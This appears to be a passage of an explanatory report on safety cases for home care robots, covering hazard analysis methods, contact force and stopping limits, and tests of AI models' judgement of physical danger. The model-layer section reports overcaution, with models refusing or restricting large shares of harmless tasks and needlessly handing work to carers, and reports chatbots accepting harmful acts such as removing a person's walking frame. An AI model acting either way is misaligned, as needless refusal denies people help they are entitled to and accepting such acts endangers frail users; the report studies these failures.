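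A second gap was the harm that the robot might do to relatives and pets. The analysis covered them only as distractions or dangers to the person being dressed. In the running example, the daughter could trip over the robot's base while her mother sits safely in the armchair.

Long-term effects are also hard to find by analysing a single run of a task. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest an extra guide word, "periodically", which would prompt health experts to ask what happens when the robot repeats an action for months. They give the example that help given too often could lead to dependence. A woman whose robot fetches everything may walk less and lose some of the strength that keeps her from falling, even if the robot makes every delivery correctly.

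Adding more people, health conditions and rooms would close some of these gaps, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large for any team to work through. A narrow top claim limits how many combinations need to be considered. The study's criticisms are expert judgements about one task. Without a record of accidents to compare against, nobody can say how many real hazards are missing from the 146 it found.

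### Harms to dignity and autonomy

The MammoBot and dressing studies both put non-physical harm in a single category, "annoyance". Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that such harm can be as serious as deep distress, and that small harms can add up over many interactions. Under this classification, a robot could humiliate someone every day and the harm would still be rated as "annoyance".

*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) adapts HAZOP to look for these harms. Its eight guide words are more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply each word to a function, the robot's physical design or its degree of autonomy to form a "what if" question for discussion. They compare the robot's behaviour with what the user expects, whereas SHARD analysts compare it with what the designer intended. Plain stories about the robot let people without technical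 training take part. In the running example, participants might ask, "What if the robot wipes her arm with more autonomy than she expects?" She might feel handled like an object even if the pad never hurts her.

Menon and colleagues tried this with five university researchers and, separately, with thirteen schoolchildren aged 13 to 17. The robots reminded people to take medicine, offered a video call to someone who seemed lonely, and coached stretching exercises. The groups identified the hazard that a user might forget having agreed to be monitored, a realistic worry if the user has dementia. They also identified erosion of confidence, in which repeated prompts make people doubt their own feelings. This second hazard does not appear in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots.

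After the school workshop, 75% of those who answered the relevant question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. But there was no comparison group, none of the three functions involved physical help, and no care recipients took part. Menon and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The method seems worth an afternoon of a design team's time, but it can't yet support a claim that the team has found the important harms to dignity.

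### A worked example: wiping a forearm

In the running example, one step of the wiping task begins with the woman's forearm on the armrest. The robot lowers a damp pad near her elbow, draws it to her wrist and lifts it off. The table shows the five SHARD guide words applied to that stroke.

| Guide word | Deviation | Plausible cause | Possible effect | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
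| Omission | The pad stops halfway and does not lift off | Her sleeve slides down and hides her wrist from the camera | She pulls free and the pad drags across her skin | Lift the pad straight off if the stroke stalls or her arm moves |
| Commission | The robot starts a wipe that she did not ask for | It mistakes a voice on the television for hers | She is startled and jerks her arm against the pad | Ask her, and wait for her agreement, before each wipe |
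| Early | The pad comes down before her arm is at rest | The robot takes a brief pause for readiness | The pad catches skin that is still moving | Wait until her arm has been still for a set time |
| Late | The pad comes down a minute after she agreed | The robot is slow to plan the stroke | She has forgotten agreeing and pulls away in fright | Ask again if too much time has passed |
| Value | The pad presses too hard | The force sensor has drifted | Her skin tears | Check the sensor daily and limit the force separately |

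Each guide word can be read in other ways. Omission, for example, also covers a wipe that never happens, after which she may get up to wash at the basin. The delay in the "late" row would only annoy many people, but because of her memory it could lead to injury. Pumfrey's order of preference puts eliminating the hazard first, so the team should also ask whether the robot needs to wipe her at all, or whether on a good day it could hand her the cloth instead.

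STPA adds a hazard involving the carer. Suppose the robot has paused because the woman moved. The unsafe control action is the carer pressing "resume" while the woman is leaning forward to stand, which brings the pad down on a moving arm. The carer is in the kitchen, as the top claim allows, and sees only "paused" on the phone. After a dozen harmless pauses that week, pressing "resume" has become a habit. Nothing has broken, and the display is accurate but incomplete.

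Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe action into a constraint by reversing it. Here the constraint is that the carer must not resume while the woman's arm is moving. The carer can't see her arm from the kitchen, so the robot has to enforce it. Together with the SHARD table, this leads to three requirements, with illustrative figures:

1. The pad touches her forearm only if the forearm has been still on the armrest for at least 2 seconds and she agreed to the wipe within the last 20 seconds.
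2. If her arm moves more than 1 cm during a stroke, or the stroke stalls, the pad lifts clear of her skin within 0.1 seconds.
3. After any pause, the pad stays at least 20 cm from her until someone presses a button on the back of the robot, out of her reach from the chair, and the first requirement is met again.

A tester can check all three requirements with a dummy arm that moves at scripted moments, a timer and a phone that keeps sending "resume". The second requirement reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If she snatches her arm away at 0.5 m/s, it travels 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, so the force limits in the mechanical layer have to make 5 cm of dragging tolerable. The third requirement means the carer must walk to the living room after every pause. If the robot pauses needlessly several times a day, the carer will probably stop using it for wiping.

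### Signs of a poor hazard analysis

A reviewer can spot some weaknesses without knowing much about the robot, such as a table in which every row refers to "the user". In the running example, "the user" could mean the woman, her daughter or the carer. Treating them as one person would hide the "resume" hazard, because a single user would know whether she was standing up.

Another problem is a hazard list that contains only component faults, such as a failed motor, a dead battery or a blocked camera. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard because it is only a possible cause of one. Starting from causes makes it easy to overlook other causes. In the forearm table, only the case in the value row requires a faulty part.

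The absence of care recipients is harder to notice, because reports often describe consultation in general terms. A reviewer should check who took part in each step. In the MammoBot study, patient representatives helped shape the workflow, but Stefanakos and colleagues do not list them among the people who applied SHARD. The people who applied it rated holding a patient in position longer than necessary as an annoyance, but someone with a spinal injury might have rated it higher.

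In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) argue that potential users, healthcare professionals, relatives and the general public should all inform the development of assistive robots. There is slight evidence that the choice of participants affects what a team finds. In the *X-HAZOP* workshops, the schoolchildren noticed sooner than the researchers that a robot's prompts to exercise or socialise might clash with a user's culture.

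A long workshop may be too much for a woman with early dementia. The team could instead visit her at home with the robot switched off, let her handle the pad, and watch what she does when someone moves it towards her arm. If she takes hold of it and starts wiping her own arm, the team should add that to the table.

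## The mechanical layer: force, stability and stopping

The hazard analysis allows the wiping pad to drag up to 5 cm across the woman's forearm before it lifts away. Whether this injures her skin depends on how hard the pad presses, so the safety case needs figures for how much force a body can tolerate. It also has to show that the robot won't topple onto her, that it can stop in time, and that stopping won't hurt her.

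### How the contact limits work

The best-known limits on contact force and pressure are in ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that work beside people. It sets the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply at each of 29 points on the body. The limits are based on pain, on the reasoning that contact too gentle to hurt is also too gentle to injure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them partly to a University of Mainz project in which researchers pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until it hurt.

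Quasi-static contact is clamping or steady pressing, as when an arm traps a hand against a table. Transient contact is a blow that lasts less than half a second and leaves the body free to recoil. People tolerate more force in a brief blow, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and merged the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into it, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The contact limits moved into an annex unchanged, as Zanella and colleagues point out. But the revision abandoned the idea of a "collaborative robot", and only an application can now count as collaborative. The limits may change soon. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, records that work on a replacement for the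 2016 ISO/TS 15066 began in June 2025.

These are factory standards, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Developers of care robots still use the factory limits because they cover most of the body and come with a method for converting a force limit into a speed limit.

That method treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the part of the body it hits, and the spring is the flesh in between. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², and the spring has stored F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

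v_max = F_max / √(k·μ), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here v_max is the closing speed at impact in metres per second, F_max is the allowed peak force in newtons, and k is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre. The effective masses of the body part and the robot, in kilograms, are m_H and m_R, and μ is the "reduced mass", which combines the two and is smaller than either.

Effective mass is the mass that takes part in a collision, which may differ from what the part weighs. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 assigns it 2 kg because some of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A standing person's thigh counts as 75 kg because a leg that is carrying the body can't swing away. For a robot, the document adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate often overestimated the danger but underestimated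 it in some positions of the robot arm.

### A bump to the chest

Suppose the 40 kg example robot rolls into someone's chest. The ISO limit for force on the breastbone is 140 N for slow pressure and twice that, 280 N, for a brief blow. The usual values for a chest are an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), so μ is 20 kg and the highest safe speed is 280 / √(25,000 × 20), or about 0.40 m/s. At its top speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot would exceed the limit even for a healthy adult.

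Speed is proportional to force in this formula, so a developer who halves the allowed force because the person is frail must also halve the speed, to 0.20 m/s. A lower moving mass allows a higher speed. If only the arm moves, and its moving parts weigh 6 kg and carry a 1 kg load, its effective mass is 4 kg and it could touch the same chest at 0.93 m/s.

The permissible speed is much lower if the person cannot recoil. When a woman is sitting against the back of an armchair, her chest behaves as if it had infinite mass, so μ equals the robot's full 40 kg. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the lower, quasi-static force limit when clamping is possible, which gives a maximum speed of 140 / √(25,000 × 40), or 0.14 m/s.

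In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues criticise a rule in the final draft of the revised ISO 10218 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, arguing that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed. The example supports their argument, since at 0.25 m/s the robot would press the seated woman's chest with a peak force of 250 N.

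The formula covers only the first peak. If the wheels keep driving after the impact, the robot keeps pushing, so a separate limit on motor force must hold that push below the quasi-static value.

### Whose pain set the limits

Researchers in Magdeburg, Germany, tested the limits on a larger scale. They pressed or struck 112 volunteers until each reported slight pain, covering 28 body sites in total. All were of working age, which in Germany meant 16 to 67, and the average age in each group was between 36 and 42. The researchers excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. They did not test the neck muscle, because their medical advisers feared damage to the nerves beneath it, and instead estimated its limit from measurements at the temple.

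Other studies had even narrower groups. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 men aged 20 to 29, excluding anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, heart disease, asthma, a metal joint or any disease of the nerves, muscles or bones. For *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), which had similar exclusions, researchers struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum. All of these studies would have excluded an 84-year-old woman with osteoporosis.

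The limits are not especially cautious even for the people who did take part. ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain below the limit. The force limits can be well above the level that causes pain. Three quarters of the young men whom Han and colleagues tested felt pain by 50 N at the breastbone and by 45 N on the forearm muscle, where the ISO limits are 140 N and 160 N.

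In healthy adults this may not matter much, since pain usually comes well before damage. The Magdeburg tests injured nobody, and the researchers cite early evidence that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first hurts. But that margin may not hold for an older person with fragile skin. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing, and the woman in the example may feel pain but be unable to say where it came from.

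### Setting a limit without data on older bodies

Data on older bone are sparse, and data on older skin under robot contact are even harder to find. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, cite evidence that people over 70 have a higher risk of shinbone fracture in a collision, by a factor of 1.68 for men and 1.89 for women. A designer can't convert these shinbone factors into a force limit for a forearm.

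Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that acceptable limits depend on the user and the context. Contact near a premature baby's head, for example, needs evidence specific to that vulnerability. The same reasoning applies to very old people, but there is little such evidence for them, and designers still have to set a limit.

One option is to cut the healthy-adult limit, say by half, and record the cut as an assumption in the safety case. This is better than using the full limit, but the factor of one half is a guess, and the pain studies provide no basis for choosing it over one third.

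Where the task allows it, it is better to start from the force the task needs. Wiping a forearm takes a few newtons. If a soft spring behind the pad limits the force to 4 N over 20 cm², the pressure is 0.2 N/cm², about a thousandth of the ISO limit for the forearm. Even a tenfold error in estimating what her skin can take would then matter little, at least for straight pressing. The developer can use the reduced ISO limit for accidental contact, where no task sets the force, and ask a nurse to check her skin after each of the first few sessions.

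### Edges, corners and dragging

The ISO limits assume a blunt contact surface of at least 1 cm², but a home robot carries forks, phones and cups with chipped rims, and its own gripper may have corners.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto pigs' toes and chicken drumsticks, which stood in for human fingers. The weights were tipped with an aluminium wedge, corner or thin sheet and landed at 0.2 to 2 m/s on tissue that could not move away. The corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 N and pig skin at an average of 496 N, though the pig results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 391 N.

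The figure for chicken is about half the ISO limit for slow pressure on a forearm, and a quarter of the limit for a blow. Thumm and colleagues conclude from this study that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when something sharp clamps a person. Human hand skin probably falls between chicken and pig skin in how easily it is damaged. It is about 2.3 mm thick on the back of the hand, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 mm for chicken and 1 to 6 mm for pig, and heat treatment at slaughter toughens pig skin. The chicken figure may well be the safer guide for an old woman's thin skin.

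Most accidental contact is a glancing blow. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied such blows in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* by swinging a weighted pendulum at pigs' feet mounted on a second pendulum, which could recoil as an arm would. They ran 1,080 tests at two angles, and open injuries occurred in 11% of those at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees. A comparison with earlier tests showed that perpendicular blows were worse than either. However, sliding contact caused abrasions, which the perpendicular blows had not.

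The sharpest shape, an unrounded corner, broke the skin at energies of 0.78 J and above. The true threshold may be lower, since a few cuts occurred even in the gentlest tests. The example robot has 0.8 J of kinetic energy at 0.20 m/s, the speed that looked cautious for a blunt bump to the chest. Every corner that could reach her therefore needs rounding and padding, even if the robot moves slowly.

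These experiments don't settle whether the wiping pad is safe. The pigs' feet could swing away, whereas the woman's forearm rests on a chair, and Kirschner, Huber and colleagues explain that shear in the tissue grows when a body part can't recoil. The pad also slides for much longer than a blow lasts. The developer can control the drag, which is roughly the pressing force times the coefficient of friction. If the pad presses with 4 N and the coefficient is 0.5, the drag on her skin is 2 N. Friction can be higher on damp skin than on dry skin, so the developer needs to measure the coefficient with the actual cloth and soap. The developer could also attach the pad with a weak magnet that releases at a sideways pull of 5 N, so that the pad comes off the robot if the woman snatches her arm away.

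### Collisions and the fall that follows

The most direct evidence on mobile robots comes from a crash-test centre in Switzerland, where Paez-Granados and Billard drove a powered mobility device into a dummy the size of a small child and another the size of an average man. The device weighed 60 kg when empty, similar to a delivery robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

At 3.1 m/s, a brisk jogging pace, the child's risk of serious injury was 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult had a 33% risk of a broken shinbone. At 1.5 m/s and below, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s, or covering the robot in impact-absorbing material, can bring the risk below 5%.

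That conclusion doesn't hold for adult shins in their data, where the fracture risk was still 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 7.7% at 1.0 m/s. If their multiplier for women over 70 applies to the dummy's figure, the risk at 1.0 m/s is about 15% for a woman of that age. The example robot is slower and much lighter than the device that struck the adult dummy, but if the woman walks towards it at 0.5 m/s while it drives at full speed, they collide at 1.1 m/s.

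For her, the fall is probably the greater danger. In the tests, one of the adult dummy's three falls and 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy would have caused a serious head injury. Collision speed made little difference, because the injury depends on the height of the head above the floor. Three falls are too few for a reliable rate. The tests also can't show how often a bump leads to a fall, since a dummy doesn't try to keep its balance.

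Pain limits give no protection here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the woman weighs 55 kg and her weight acts 8 cm in front of her heels. A steady horizontal push at a height of 1 m will tip her backwards once it exceeds 55 × 9.81 × 0.08, or about 43 N, unless she steps back in time. The ISO limit for a steady push on her breastbone is more than three times that. When she is on her feet, the robot's force limit should therefore be based on her balance.

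### When she grabs the robot

A person who is losing her balance will reach for whatever is nearest, even if that is the robot. The robot has a mass of 40 kg and a half-width of support of 0.20 m, so its weight resists tipping with a moment of 40 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.20 m, or about 78 N·m. A sideways pull of about 78 N at a height of 1 m, equal to the weight of 8 kg, is enough to topple it. She would put much more force than that on a handrail.

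Leaning on the arm is also dangerous. If the arm reaches 0.5 m beyond the wheels and she presses down on the gripper, the robot tips at about 157 N, less than a third of her weight. Both figures assume a level floor and a centre of mass exactly in the middle, so a rug under one wheel or an arm already stretched out reduces them.

To withstand a 200 N push at a height of 1 m without tipping, the robot would need either a half-width of 0.51 m, which would make it too wide for most doorways, or a mass of 102 kg. The extra mass would lower the safe speed for a bump to the chest from 0.40 to 0.33 m/s, and the heavier robot would do more harm if it still fell.

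A more practical approach is to keep the robot from ever feeling like a handrail. It can travel with its arm folded and its mast low, since a pull at half the height needs twice the force to tip it. A clutch in the arm can slip at about 50 N, so that a grab moves the arm instead of the whole machine. The woman would still fall, but the robot would not land on her. The robot should also never park between her and her walking frame. If she still keeps reaching for it, the family probably needs a machine built to bear her weight, with its own safety case.

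### Stopping in time

A robot moving at 0.6 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s before its brakes act, travels 0.18 m before it begins to slow. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 0.6² / (2 × 1) = 0.18 m, for a total stopping distance of 0.36 m. If a person's foot appears 0.20 m ahead, the robot brakes for only 0.02 m before hitting it at 0.57 m/s.

The distance grows if she is walking towards the robot. The stop takes 0.9 s, and at 0.5 m/s she walks 0.45 m in that time, so the robot has to react when she is still 0.81 m away. Halving the robot's speed to 0.3 m/s cuts its own stopping distance to about 0.14 m. Harder braking helps less, because it does not shorten the delay, and it may spill the cup or tip a tall robot forwards.

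Sensing contact happens too late to reduce the force of the initial impact. In the chest example, the force peaks about 0.04 s after the robot touches the person. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports similar results for its volunteers, with average times to peak force between 0.029 and 0.041 s. A robot with a 0.3 s delay is still driving forwards at that point. Thumm and colleagues make the same objection to systems that stop on contact, and consider such systems useful mainly for limiting the steady force that follows.

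In each control cycle, Thumm and colleagues' system works out everywhere the person and the robot could be during the robot's next short movement and the braking that would follow. If they might touch, it checks whether the robot would be moving slowly enough for that type of contact, using a stricter limit where the person could be clamped. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. This lets the robot move fast when nobody is near. The safety guarantee depends on measuring the person's position to within a known error, which Thumm and colleagues did with a motion-tracking system that few homes will have.

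### When stopping causes the injury

Thumm and colleagues treat a fully stopped arm as safe, which is reasonable when the person can move away. But an arm that stops while pinning a hand keeps squeezing it, and an arm that loses power may sag onto the person beneath it.

A safe state is one the robot can stay in until help arrives without adding to the danger. For physical care, the developer has to define a safe state for each stage of each task. The table gives examples. The last row concerns a more powerful robot than the one in the running example.

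| What the robot is doing | If it freezes | If it loses power | A safer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the kitchen | It may block her way to the bathroom | It may roll on a sloping floor | Brakes on, clear of doorways |
| Handing her a cup | She pulls against a closed gripper and loses her balance | The gripper opens and the cup falls | Keep a light grip that she can overcome |
| Wiping her forearm | The pad presses on while she moves | The arm's weight settles on her | A spring lifts the pad off her skin |
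| Pinning her against the chair by mistake | The squeeze continues | Locked brakes hold the squeeze | Back away slowly along the path it came by |
| Supporting her as she stands up | She is stuck half standing | She falls | Hold her weight, then lower her to the seat |

Engineers distinguish between a stop that cuts the power at once, one that brakes first and then cuts it, and one that brakes but leaves the power on. If the robot is supporting a person's weight, it must keep holding her when it stops. The brakes must therefore engage when the power fails, and a carer needs a way to lower her by hand. Before lifting her, the robot should also check that its battery has enough charge to put her down again.

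A robot that backs away without sensing what is behind it could hit the daughter, and if the woman's sleeve has caught on the gripper, the robot will pull her arm along. A carer should be able to free the woman without using tools or restarting the software. Testers should cut the robot's power at each stage of the task with a weighted dummy in place, because a shutdown in an empty room reveals none of these problems.

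### Humanoids

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. An emergency button that cuts the power will make it fall.

A falling humanoid releases far more energy than the contact limits allow. If a robot that weighs 60 kg and stands 1.6 m tall topples from upright like a uniform pole, it releases about 470 J, and its head reaches the floor at nearly 7 m/s, more than twice the speed of the fastest crash tests. In the earlier example, the chest reached its 280 N limit after absorbing about 1.6 J, so padding can't bring the impact of such a fall within the limit.

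A controlled crouch is a better response to most faults, but it needs power, working joints and clear floor space, and the robot can't do it while someone is leaning on it. Keeping the person at least 1.6 m away would protect them, but the robot then couldn't dress, feed or steady them. For tasks within reach of a frail person, a humanoid upper body on a wide, wheeled base is much easier to justify. A developer who chooses legs has to show what happens to a person seated nearby when a knee motor fails.

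### Safety-rated functions and passive devices

Speed limits, force limits and protective stops only help if they work when something else has gone wrong. In a safety-rated function, the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the brake meets a stated limit on dangerous failures. The Robot Report notes that the revised ISO 10218 spells out many such requirements that the old edition only implied, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety.

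A common target for industrial robots is performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the example robot moves for two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, a function that only just meets that level has a 0.07% chance of failing dangerously in a year. The top claim allows a 0.1% yearly chance of an injury that needs hospital treatment. One function could account for most of that 0.1% if every dangerous failure injured her that badly, though most would not.

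The safety rating covers the whole chain, from sensing to braking. If the robot slows down only when a learned vision model recognises a person, a certified brake doesn't make the slowing safety-rated. A limit that doesn't depend on recognising anything, such as a fixed cap on wheel speed in the living room, is simpler to rate, but it keeps the robot slow even when nobody is there. Separate safety functions also must not share a cause of failure, since two force limits that read the same drifting sensor will fail together.

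Passive devices, such as padding, springs, slipping clutches and light arms, need neither sensors nor power. Padding is the simplest. In a computer model that Paez-Granados and Billard checked against their crash tests, a rubber surface cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82% compared with hard plastic.

In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) built a 3D-printed holder that snaps when a spoon hits someone too hard. They chose 65 N as the breaking force because it is the ISO limit for the face. To make sure the holder would also survive ordinary use, they measured the force of scooping dried black beans, multiplied it by 2.5 to allow for other foods, and arrived at a minimum breaking force of 25 N. A slot in the holder sets where it breaks, and a deeper slot or thinner walls make it weaker.

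Chang and colleagues tested holders by dropping them, with a weight attached, onto a force sensor. The chosen design always broke when dropped from 4.6 cm and never from 4.2 cm. At 4.4 cm, two out of three broke, and the sensor recorded a peak of 65 N for the one that survived, so the true breaking force is slightly higher. They did not test blows at an angle or use a real robot arm, and they designed the holder for sudden impacts rather than slow pressing.

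A threshold of 65 N looks too high for slow pressing. When Han and colleagues pressed on the jaw muscles of the young men in their study, 95% felt pain by 52 N, and a quarter could bear no more than 64 N. The inside of a mouth is probably more delicate than a jaw muscle. Chang and colleagues also made a holder that breaks at 45 N, which is still well above the 25 N needed for eating. The robot would need a second, lower limit on steady force, and someone would have to be close enough to take the loose spoon out of the mouth of a person who can't lift a hand.

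## The model layer: perception, planning and learned control

A robot that respects every force limit can still endanger someone by taking away the walking frame they need to stay upright. The model layer of the safety case therefore has to show that the robot usually chooses suitable actions, and that something limits the harm when it doesn't.

### One request, from microphone to motor

Suppose the woman in the running example has finished her lunch. Her empty plate is on a small table beside the armchair, and her walking frame stands just behind it. She waves a hand towards them and tells the robot to "take this away".

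A speech model turns the sound from the microphone into text. The cameras supply colour images and distances, and a vision model picks out the objects and people. A language model then has to work out what "this" means from her words, the direction of her hand and the objects nearby. A planner breaks the job into steps: drive to the table, grasp the plate, drive to the kitchen, put the plate on the counter. For each step, a programmed skill or a learned policy produces a stream of small movements. The guard checks them, and the motor controllers carry them out.

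Some of these stages are slow. In the caregiving system built by Wu and colleagues, mapping the objects took 1.15 s, picking out the relevant ones took 1.94 s and working out the rules for a step took 1.96 s, about 5 s in all. The system makes the map and the rules only once per step. A simple person detector (about 4 ms) and the guard (less than 1 ms) run continuously. If the woman reaches for her frame while the robot is driving over, the guard can keep the robot away from her hand, but the system won't update the rules until the next step.

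The request can go wrong in four ways:

- **The robot misses a person.** Her arm is under a blanket, so the robot calculates its distance from the wrong place.
- **It misreads the request.** It takes "this" to mean the frame, or responds to a voice on the television.
- **It plans a harmful act.** She really does mean the frame, because it is in her way, and the robot takes it to the kitchen and leaves her stranded.
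- **It executes a sound plan badly.** It goes for the right plate but swings its arm past her face.

These failures need different remedies. A better camera would help with the blanket, but it wouldn't stop the robot from taking the frame when she asks it to. A log that records only "task failed" is therefore of little use to a developer, and it would record the third case as a success.

### How well models judge physical danger

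In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built a test called ASIMOV-2.0 from the injury records of about 100 American hospitals. These hospitals contribute to a national system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, each with a diagnosis and a short account of what happened. The team took reports from 2023 and rebalanced them across types of injury.

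An AI model turned the reports into short scenarios and proposed an action for each. A second model criticised the drafts, and the first revised them. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately. Five people then answered four questions about each scenario: which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would change the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. The team discarded scenarios on which people disagreed too much and kept 319. It also made 287 short videos and 164 images, and paired each image with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg".

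The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, with the top models scoring 74% on how an action would change the risk and 66% on how severe the injury would then be. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Models asked to point to objects that the robot could safely handle broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

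Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented each injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 s on average. The example robot takes 0.9 s to stop from full speed, so an error of that size could use up most of the time available for stopping.

Hospital records are useful for finding accidents that a designer might not think of. But they cover only injuries that took someone to an emergency department, so they will miss many of the skin tears and frights that matter in care. The recorded accidents also happened without a robot, and a robot may cause different ones.

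*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest results, tested models on 1,092 single images and 540 short image sequences, each with an instruction. A model had to choose a response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action. It could proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting all three parts right for 56.1% of the images and 61.5% of the sequences.

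Most of Claude Opus 5.5's errors were overly cautious. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it told the robot to proceed in only 4.6% of the images that called for something safer. But it failed to choose "proceed" for 49.2% of the images where the task was harmless. The top claim for the example robot allows one needless refusal in 50 requests. The test is a deliberate collection of tricky scenes, so the rate in a living room would probably be much lower, but it would have to be about 25 times lower to meet that claim.

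In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk. In the example, this would be like recognising that the woman needs her frame but moving it "a little to one side", out of her reach.

Small models did much worse, and a robot may have to run its model on board. RoboBrain 2.0-7B, a model made for robots, told the robot to proceed with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences. After Cui and colleagues trained another small model on 40,000 safety examples, it accepted none of these requests, but it restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks. The share of recoverable failures that it needlessly handed to a person also rose, from 7.1% to 55.6%. In a care setting, a robot using such a model could often interrupt carers unnecessarily.

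Both tests used AI-generated pictures, and no robot moved in either. Some answers also didn't depend on the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on the single images and 32.3% when it had only the instructions.

### The mobility aid

An older study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the "take this away" example. The researchers asked four chatbots available in December 2023, including Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, whether it was acceptable for a robot to do various tasks, 31 of them harmful. The only harmful task that all four accepted was removing people's mobility aids without permission. The chatbots were also more likely to accept a harmful act when the request described the movements involved, such as "collect credit cards", which could be an errand, than when it named the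 harm, such as "physical theft".

These models are now several generations old, and the researchers ran each prompt only once in each version of the test. Leading models in *EmbodiSafety* accepted almost no harmful requests, which suggests that this problem has become much smaller. That isn't a direct retest, though, because whether moving a walking frame is dangerous depends on who needs it and whether they agreed. The developer should test this request on the exact model in the robot, in many wordings, with the frame in view and the woman both seated and standing.

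### Seeing, and being right every time

Even a model with excellent judgement will fail if it mistakes a walking frame for a clothes rack. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of whether models can answer 544 elementary questions, some with images, correctly every time. Google says leading models improved significantly on it in the six months before its launch. According to the accompanying technical report, they are still less reliable across repeated tries than on single ones, and most of their errors are in visual perception. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things people see easily.

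A robot that understood 97% of requests correctly would still make about two errors a week at ten requests a day. Google's test doesn't measure the error rate in a home, since its questions cover such things as the colours of letters in a neon sign. The gap between results on single and repeated tries is more useful here. If the robot correctly leaves the frame alone on Monday, that is only weak evidence that it will do so on Tuesday, when the light is different and she words the request another way.

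### What learned policies do in a dangerous scene

The tests so far concern models that answer in words. A vision-language-action model outputs movements, and it may have no way to refuse except by staying still. *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 learned policies on 1,200 scenes in which carrying out the instruction would be dangerous, such as moving a blade near a hand or turning on a tap over a full sink. Ten policies produced a movement in every scene, and the other three did so in at least 95.67% of scenes.

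Yin and colleagues ran the policies on images, without a robot, and counted any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, even movement away from the person. The result means that a developer can't count on a policy like these to refuse by staying still, but it doesn't mean that 13 policies would injure someone 95% of the time.

After Yin and colleagues trained one of the policies to stay still in dangerous scenes, its rate of unsafe behavior fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. The rate was lowest in scenes involving hands (0.5%) and highest in those with objects that might fall (18%), where the danger is less obvious from the instruction. However, the policy's success rate on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. Staying still is also the wrong response when a robot is already supporting someone's weight.

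### Limits the policy cannot change

Designers usually let the learned policy propose movements within limits that it cannot change. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots need several layers of context-aware safeguards. For example, a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto a hand. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three lines of defence they propose: explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

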